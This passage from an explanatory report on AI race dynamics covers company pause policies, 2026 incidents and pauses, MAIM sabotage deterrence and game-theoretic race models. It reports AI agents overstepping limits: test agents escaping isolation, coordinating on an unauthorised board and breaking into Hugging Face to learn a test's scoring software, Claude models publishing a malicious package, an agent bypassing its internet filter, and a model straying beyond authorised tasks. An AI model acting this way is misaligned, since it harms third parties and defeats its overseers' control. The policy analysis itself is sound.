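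Preparation has another advantage over restriction if the leader can't be trusted. A restriction leaves the strongest system with its developer and whomever the developer approves, so it offers little protection if they are the ones planning to seize power. A ministry that can run without the developer's AI, or an army that requires several officers to approve an order, has some protection against both the leader and its imitators.

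## What AI companies promised about pausing, and what they did

A developer with a lead can use some of it to pause and work on safety, and several companies have said when they would do so. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Companies have since made such promises depend on what their rivals do, through competitor clauses that loosen a company's duties under its safety policy if rivals do not observe similar ones.

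### The competitor clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. A model needs strong safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

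OpenAI made an exception in case another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. "We may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote when it announced the policy. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it may then lower its own safeguards only if it

- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
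- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 80%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 81% if it judged that this would add little to the overall risk. That judgement might be right if nearly everyone OpenAI refused could get the same help from the rival. But OpenAI makes the judgement itself, and if every careful company did the same, their safeguards would all end up only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Critics singled out the clause allowing this when the policy appeared, Fortune (2025) reported.

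Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations.

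| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
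| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" models are those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The appendix makes no firm promise about a close race in which some competitor is careless or can't show that it is careful. It says only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such a race. Anthropic was in roughly this kind of race during 2026.

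When nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI's policy keeps its strict duties in place, while Anthropic's lets the company do as it thinks best. OpenAI can relax its duties only if it has evidence that a rival is careless. Anthropic must delay only when it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic does make it harder to quietly use competition as a reason to go ahead. If its decision rests largely on the claim that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

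Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month had no such clause, but Meta judged a model partly by whether it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A model that could do no more than a rival's existing model might therefore be exempt from the strictest rules.

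### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one paused, the others would carry on. The careful developer would then fall behind and could no longer study the most advanced systems or influence how others build them, while the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it predicted this outcome, though it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

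A rival that doubts the danger would probably go ahead, but one that shares the worry might welcome the chance to slow down. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they would, if everyone else did too. Semafor reports that both also suggested no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

How much of its lead a company loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses and what it stops. If a company is two months ahead of a reckless rival and makes no progress for six weeks while the rival continues at full speed, it is still more than two weeks ahead. After a six-month pause, it would be four months behind. Most pauses would reduce the lead by less than this, because a company that stops one kind of training can keep improving its existing models, and because rivals that copy the leader would have less to copy. The argument against pausing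 is therefore much stronger for a long pause than a short one.

The claim that staying in front reduces harm is the hardest to establish. A leading company can find faults that appear only in the most capable models, and governments are more likely to listen to it, but it has to use its position for those purposes. Its releases give rivals something to imitate and a reason to hurry, and its experiments can go wrong. If it lowers its standards to stay ahead, it gives up part of what made its lead valuable.

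Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. A single company might also be unable to build the strictest protections. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that companies could not yet protect a model's weights against the most capable states, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

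This last reason can support either side. If a company can't protect its model from a hostile state, the original pledge would have required it to stop, perhaps for years. Anthropic treats that as a sign that the pledge was unrealistic. A critic could reply that the pledge existed for this case, and that a company unable to secure a dangerous model should not build it. Which view is better depends largely on whether a more dangerous competitor would build the model anyway.

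Every company can also argue at the same time that pausing would be useless because the others would continue. If three companies would each pause only with good evidence that the other two were being careful, and none can verify what the others are doing, all three keep going. Each can then cite the others as proof that a pause would have been useless. The companies can sincerely believe this even though their own reasoning is what keeps all three from pausing.

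OpenAI now complains of the same uncertainty as Anthropic. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's policy faced its first serious test in July 2026, when the company found that its own AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents for hacking skills. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers on 20 July.

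METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

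Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the agents showed no sign of hostility towards it. They used another company's computers to pursue a narrow aim connected with their test. Malice and recklessness are attitudes of a developer, and neither describes the agents well. OpenAI could be called reckless for giving capable hacking agents a weak enclosure, though a careful developer can also misjudge an enclosure, particularly when the agents are better at finding gaps than any it has tested before.

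If the target had been a foreign defence ministry, its officials would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from an American company's systems. OpenAI didn't know what had happened until at least a week after the attack ended, so it could not have told them sooner. The ministry might well have assumed that the US government was responsible and retaliated.

The July delay also casts doubt on OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires the company to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own safeguards had failed, even with full access to its records, and it would know much less about a rival's safeguards.

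Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. The three break-ins by Claude, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, also happened during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models involved published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A policy that restricts only the release of models would not have prevented any of these attacks.

### What the companies paused

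Companies held back training, tests or releases at least six times in the following months or shortly before.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run of such training | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's growing hacking skills |
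| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Followed its models' break-ins |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date announced | Agents that escaped their restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Results of internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident, according to the company |
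| Meta, 2026 | The release of Muse | Several months | Safety and security concerns |

OpenAI's pause in August coincided with a second test of its policy. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Two days later, it began giving the model to selected customers.

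OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it could end the halt by finishing its own rules. It did add protections, and stressed that they were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. But it built the model, wrote the standard and decided that the model met it, all within a few weeks.

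One of those protections may slow OpenAI more than the August pause did, although a permanent safeguard attracts less attention than a pause. Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, ten months of work would take 12, and the company would lose two months a year, compared with two weeks for the pause.

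The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed its internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By December it had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the paused work must have restarted within about two months.

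Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it was authorised to work on. OpenAI gave up a product launch, but the decision may have been partly commercial, because customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to outsiders but pleased its users.

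Anthropic's November delay of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model is the best example of a pause without an obvious trigger. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

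Amodei's account of the motive is hard to check. Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins by its own models since July, which could have influenced the decision even if no single one caused it. The company's shares had started trading on 19 November, and Amodei used the occasion to defend its commitment to adjust the pace of training to safety, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). New shareholders could reasonably dislike a delay, which makes the delay more convincing than the speech.

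Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, and neither applied, because its rivals were close behind and nobody had shown that all of them were safe. It delayed voluntarily for six weeks, nine months after dropping its pledge, which might have required a longer delay.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. It also reported that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right".

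Inspection was the easiest step to promise because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. But evaluators working inside several companies could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's policy calls for and that OpenAI says it lacks. They would need to apply similar standards at each company and be independent enough to publish unfavourable findings.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the second step. According to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), he argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe and aligned with their users, and cited Meta's delay of Muse. The delay shows that a company can hold a model back without an agreement. But commercial incentives mainly protect customers, and Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that attacked it. Hugging Face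 could sue, and suing helps when a victim survives and can identify the attacker, but no lawsuit could compensate a society for a catastrophe.

Employees also pressed for restraint, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before he fully owned his shares in the company. Executives may gain from describing their products as dangerously powerful, but Coxon's warning apparently cost him money, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. Sincere and well-informed people at the same companies disagree with him, however.

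The US government favoured a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

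None of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to pause. Their value will depend on whether auditors can examine unreleased models and publish what they find, which could let a company considering a pause learn whether its rivals are being careful. Auditors who only confirm that each company follows its own rules would have had little to object to in August, when OpenAI was rewriting its rules around Astra.

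In late November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, also issued a warning. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint, and that the whole industry would probably have to change course. He did not say whether Meta was on the wrong course. Expansión reports that he named no specific changes in the essay. But after criticism, he pointed out that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to let models improve themselves.

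That request would slow the race if companies followed it, even though Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. It also suits Meta, which earns its money from products with billions of users and trails the leaders in capability. A limit on self-improvement would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI more than Meta, so they have reason to suspect Meta's motive, though they may agree with the proposal.

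OpenAI's 30 November statement came a few hours after Amodei proposed laws on the pace of development. In it, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits, based partly on perplexity, on how far AI may surpass people. They also called for companies to prove at each new level that their safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how the limits would be enforced, and that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

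### Whether rivals used the pauses

Each company paused without waiting for another to stop first. Three of the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents involving their own systems, and only Anthropic's November delay was, by the company's account, purely precautionary. The two chief executives' suggestion that a single company could not slow down without regulators therefore proved too strong, at least for pauses of a few weeks.

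Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broadest pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. Neither launch is evidence that a rival took advantage of the pause, because companies need months to train and test a model, and Anthropic released its model before the pause became public. Showing that a rival exploited a pause would require evidence that it sped up training or shortened its tests in response, and no such evidence has emerged.

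Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI's September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Later test scores fit that claim but suggest that the cost was modest. In early September, OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. By December, Anthropic's best model scored 65 and OpenAI's newest scored 62. Anthropic's best score had risen by about four points a month, so a three-point gap represents roughly three weeks of progress. This comparison is crude, because one release can move a company by more than three points and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index.

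It is too early to judge how much Anthropic will lose by its delay, because the affected model would not have been finished until 2027. OpenAI could use the six weeks to get ahead, or it could take the delay as a sign that its closest rival is willing to slow down. It responded publicly by asking for common standards, which required no sacrifice. Delaying its own next large training run by the same amount would be better evidence that it meant what it said.

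## Sabotage, deterrence and agreement between states

A company that distrusts its rivals can speed up or slow down its own AI work. A state can also use spies, hackers or missiles to stop a rival. Preventive sabotage means disabling a rival's AI project before it yields a decisive strategic advantage. A state has a reason to consider sabotage whenever it expects power to shift against it and can still prevent the shift.

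The strength of that reason depends on how likely the shift is and how well sabotage works. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose a state values its present position at 50 and life under a dominant rival at 10, and that retaliation and lost trade after sabotage would subtract 15 from either value. If sabotage were certain to succeed, it would be worthwhile once the state saw more than a 37.5% chance (15/40) that the rival's project would bring dominance. If sabotage worked only 60% of the time, the chance would have to exceed 62.5%. A state may therefore leave a frightening project alone because it doubts that an attack would succeed.

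The rival could promise not to abuse its advantage, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was dominant. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that the United States could partly address this by training its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same rule. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly. Beijing would also need some way to check that the systems had the rule.

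### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of such sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who is now at Meta. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and that expecting this should discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

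Most AI projects would not count as such a bid. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, singles out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A laboratory where AI merely assists human researchers would not qualify. An intelligence recursion might give one state an overwhelming lead or produce a system that nobody controls, so even that state's allies would have reason to object.

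Rivals would escalate in steps:

1. Espionage shows them how far the project has come.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, delays the project without an open confrontation.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data centres or power plants.

A state that starts with the mildest steps shows that it is serious and leaves time for talks. Delaney extends the list to assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the more extreme steps.

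Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain in advance what would make them escalate and to keep discussing where the limits are. They also want states to let each other verify what their AI projects are doing, and to avoid protecting those projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection itself as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests anyone who favours this arrangement should also want data centres far from cities and military bases, so that a rival could destroy one with fewer deaths and less risk of a wider war.

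### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI that could dominate rivals or escape control |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender stands to lose | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |
| What each side has to preserve | Enough weapons to retaliate | Its ability to find and damage the other's project |
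| Whether it depends on identifying the attacker | Yes, because retaliation needs a target | No, because the damage halts the project whoever did it |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that deterrence in AI would not resemble nuclear deterrence. They object, among other things, that attackers are hard to identify and retaliation is unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on neither attribution nor retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Both aim to stop a rival before it gains the capability, but the comparison understates MAIM's risks because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China do.

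A state that defies a threat of sabotage also has much less to lose than it would in a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If a state thinks it has a 30% chance of finishing despite its rivals' efforts, it might as well try, unless trying would bring some further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. Threats of sabotage could therefore slow a determined state and give its rivals a warning, but whether they would deter it depends mainly on how much it fears a wider war.

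### Would it work?

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, with China as the saboteur, and estimates how likely each is given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

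If all three hold, threats or acts of sabotage will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone, which is the first conclusion. Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability of about 25%. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate raises the result to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%, so the result is better read as "quite possible but less likely than not" than as a precise figure.

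China would probably see the danger if progress towards superintelligence took months or years, since its intelligence services watch American laboratories closely. But spies can more easily report what a system does than predict how it will affect the balance of power. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, likewise predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This scepticism makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments less likely to prepare.

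The second claim is partly about what sabotage can achieve. Frontier training takes place in a few enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. Cyberattacks alone may not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that even states with strong hackers have rarely caused severe, targeted damage this way in wartime. China might also prefer stealing American models to destroying them, especially if it expects to stay only months behind.

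Whether the United States would back down is harder to judge. Its public would presumably rather share power with China than risk a nuclear war, and the government could present a retreat as caution about its own technology. But Delaney thinks American officials might mistake the threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. They would also be unlikely to back down if China kept building advanced AI while it attacked, so China would probably have to slow down too.

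Delaney's second conclusion is that people should try to bring about MAIM because a slow, joint advance under threat of sabotage is the safest realistic path. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how likely MAIM is to arise by itself. Suppose that an unrestrained race has a 40% chance of ending in an AI catastrophe, and that MAIM would halve this chance but might start a nuclear war. Someone who considered the two disasters equally bad should prefer MAIM as long as the chance of war was below 25%, the point at which the total risk under MAIM would also be 40% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40). Nobody can estimate these chances well, so people who accept the theory's account of how states behave can still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM.

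### Mistakes, hidden projects and red lines

A state could attack because of faulty intelligence, for instance by mistaking an ordinary data centre for the home of a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which gives states a reason to strike early with or without a theory of deterrence. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage and prepared its forces for it may find it easier to decide to attack. Their argument therefore also depends on their proposals for talks and verification preventing more mistakes than these preparations cause.

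Secrecy is a more serious problem because it would probably grow. Engineers could spread training across many sites, move it into protected facilities, or use AI to repair security flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state would have to either do nothing or risk nuclear war. They also expect better algorithms and hardware to keep lowering the computing power that a dangerous project needs. MAIM might therefore hold for some years and then fail. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that it will last until states can adopt something more verifiable.

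The third problem is deciding when to act. A laboratory might have AI do 60% of its research in January, 80% in June and 95% in December, while a few people still approve the results. It never quite reaches full autonomy, and no single month looks like the moment to attack. Delaney calls this kind of gradual advance salami-slicing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that deterrence also assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect early enough to prevent the next stage. Its author, David Abecassis, thinks automated research might need only days or weeks to produce superintelligence.

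Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that states can agree on an earlier limit if this proves too optimistic. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. However, a country knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a laboratory that automates its research a little more each month may not realise that it is provoking anyone, and its own government may not know what the laboratory is doing.

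Two of Rehman's co-authors have since proposed a different approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that attacking it would achieve little. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the Cold War, protecting missiles made both sides safer because neither could hope to win by striking first. Protecting an AI project also discourages attack, but it protects any bid for dominance too. Resilience therefore reassures rivals only if they trust that the project is not such a bid, which may be why Mazarr adds assurances.

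### Rogue developers without a state

A threat of sabotage deters only those with something to lose. A cult that wants the world to end would not fear losing a data centre, and a gang that runs a downloaded model on a few rented machines has no data centre to lose. States can threaten whoever shelters or supplies such a group, but only if they can identify the group. A reckless company is easier to restrain, because it has buildings, staff, investors and a government that can regulate it.

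Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose dealing with rogue actors separately, by limiting what they can obtain. Governments would track advanced AI chips, somewhat as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, and prevent the chips from reaching such groups. Developers would guard model weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. These measures don't require anyone to guess what a group wants or fears, which is an advantage against people who may welcome death.

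Chip controls do little about open-weight models, which a group can run or alter on a few servers, so they need to be combined with decisions about which models to publish. If a state tracks every chip but lets its developers release the weights of a capable hacking model, a group can download that model, which is easier than acquiring the chips to build one.

Deterring states can also conflict with keeping models away from criminals. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM may not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security on a common five-level scale, because MAIM requires rivals to be able to see inside a project and disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put today's companies at about level two or three. A company could aim for security that keeps out criminals but not the best intelligence services. However, a foreign service that stole the weights might then lose them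 or pass them to a group it supports.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Two states may be able to end a race for advanced AI without threats if each prefers to stop when the other stops. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, each races only because it expects the other to, so good evidence that the other has stopped may be enough. Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In that case, a promise to stop is worthless unless somebody enforces it.

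The two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, which has not yet been peer reviewed, can produce either situation. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves its chances of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

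In the model, when two equally capable states compete and the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time.

| | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 3, rival pauses | C = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whether its rival races or pauses, but if both race, each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. When C is 3, they face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by matching its rival. A state should then pause if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below about 52%. If C were 6, that threshold would rise to 87%. A government that fears a catastrophe more therefore needs less trust in its rival to pause.

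Two thresholds separate the outcomes. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1,

and prefers to pause even if the rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1.

Here P is the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner's AI is safe (0.85), and B measures how much racing improves a state's odds. B is smaller when there is more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas give these ranges of C for each stable outcome:

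| Situation | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| The same, but a safe loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, leader has a 73% chance if both choose alike | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
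| Winner takes all, leader has an 88% chance if both choose alike | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Sharing the benefits and greater uncertainty both make a mutual pause easier to reach. A clear lead has mixed effects. Once C exceeds 1.4, a leader with an 88% chance of winning will pause even if its rival doesn't, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. The follower has little chance of winning safely, so it gives up less by taking the risk. If the United States is the leader, convincing Beijing that superintelligence could escape control may therefore matter more than convincing Washington.

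The word "pause" can mislead because a state that pauses in this model can still win. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. This is more like an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully than a ban, under which neither state would win. The model also leaves out cheating and represents each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This shows that the public and many experts are worried, but it is weaker evidence about the leaders who would have to order a pause. President Trump, for example,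 has promised never to stifle AI.

### Whether a nation should race

The case for racing is strongest when a rival will race whatever anyone else does. A country that holds back then avoids little of the danger and may end up living under the rival's system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on superintelligence reached many officials in Washington, argued that a comfortable lead also improves safety, because the leader can use part of it for alignment research at the most dangerous moment. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, since a leader that is further ahead can be more cautious.

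Advocates of racing have other good arguments. Researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and such systems could help with the research. AI that cured diseases and raised incomes would do more good the sooner it arrived. If an authoritarian government gained lasting dominance, its subjects might never be able to undo it, which gives democracies a reason to accept some risk now.

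Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is not in a nation's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff to 1 if both race, because of the risks of haste, and to 3 for racing alone, because the winner may fail to gain a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

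With these numbers, however, racing is never the worse choice. It ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races. A state therefore needs some other reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the further benefits of cooperation, and the possibility that a catastrophe would be far worse than the rival's dominance. Their most persuasive point is that a state's choice influences its rival's. If America races, China has more reason to race too, so a country that races because it considers a race inevitable may be causing one.

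Their argument about safety research doesn't depend on the payoffs. Tests that show a system is dangerous are useful only if somebody can then stop, and a race makes stopping harder. If a race also makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each system before a more capable one replaces it. More capable systems might make up for some of the lost time by doing part of the research, but nobody yet knows how much. They also can't speed up everything that safety requires, since parliaments and international negotiations take time.

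*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so it isn't independent support for that paper. It warns the United States of three dangers. The first is that America could lose the race it started. The second is that the race could lead to war, because AI is hard to count and each side could overestimate its own strength, and because automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan adds to this danger because it makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. The third is that humans could lose control of AI, in which case it would make little difference which country was ahead.

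The three authors object that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China refrained from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accepted American terms or lost a confrontation that did tolerable damage. Washington would also have to use its lead to improve safety rather than to gain more power, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. They add that an American monopoly could help someone seize power at home. These objections are serious for a plan to achieve dominance, but weaker for keeping a modest lead as insurance, for example by guarding model weights and limiting chip exports, which need not make American developers any less careful.

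This dispute depends heavily on whether China is racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no full race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. The US government has also loosened its chip controls several times, for instance to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, though it has recently limited the renting of overseas computing power to Chinese companies. The two countries may not be racing as hard as American rhetoric suggests, but they could easily start to.

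### Talks between Washington and Beijing

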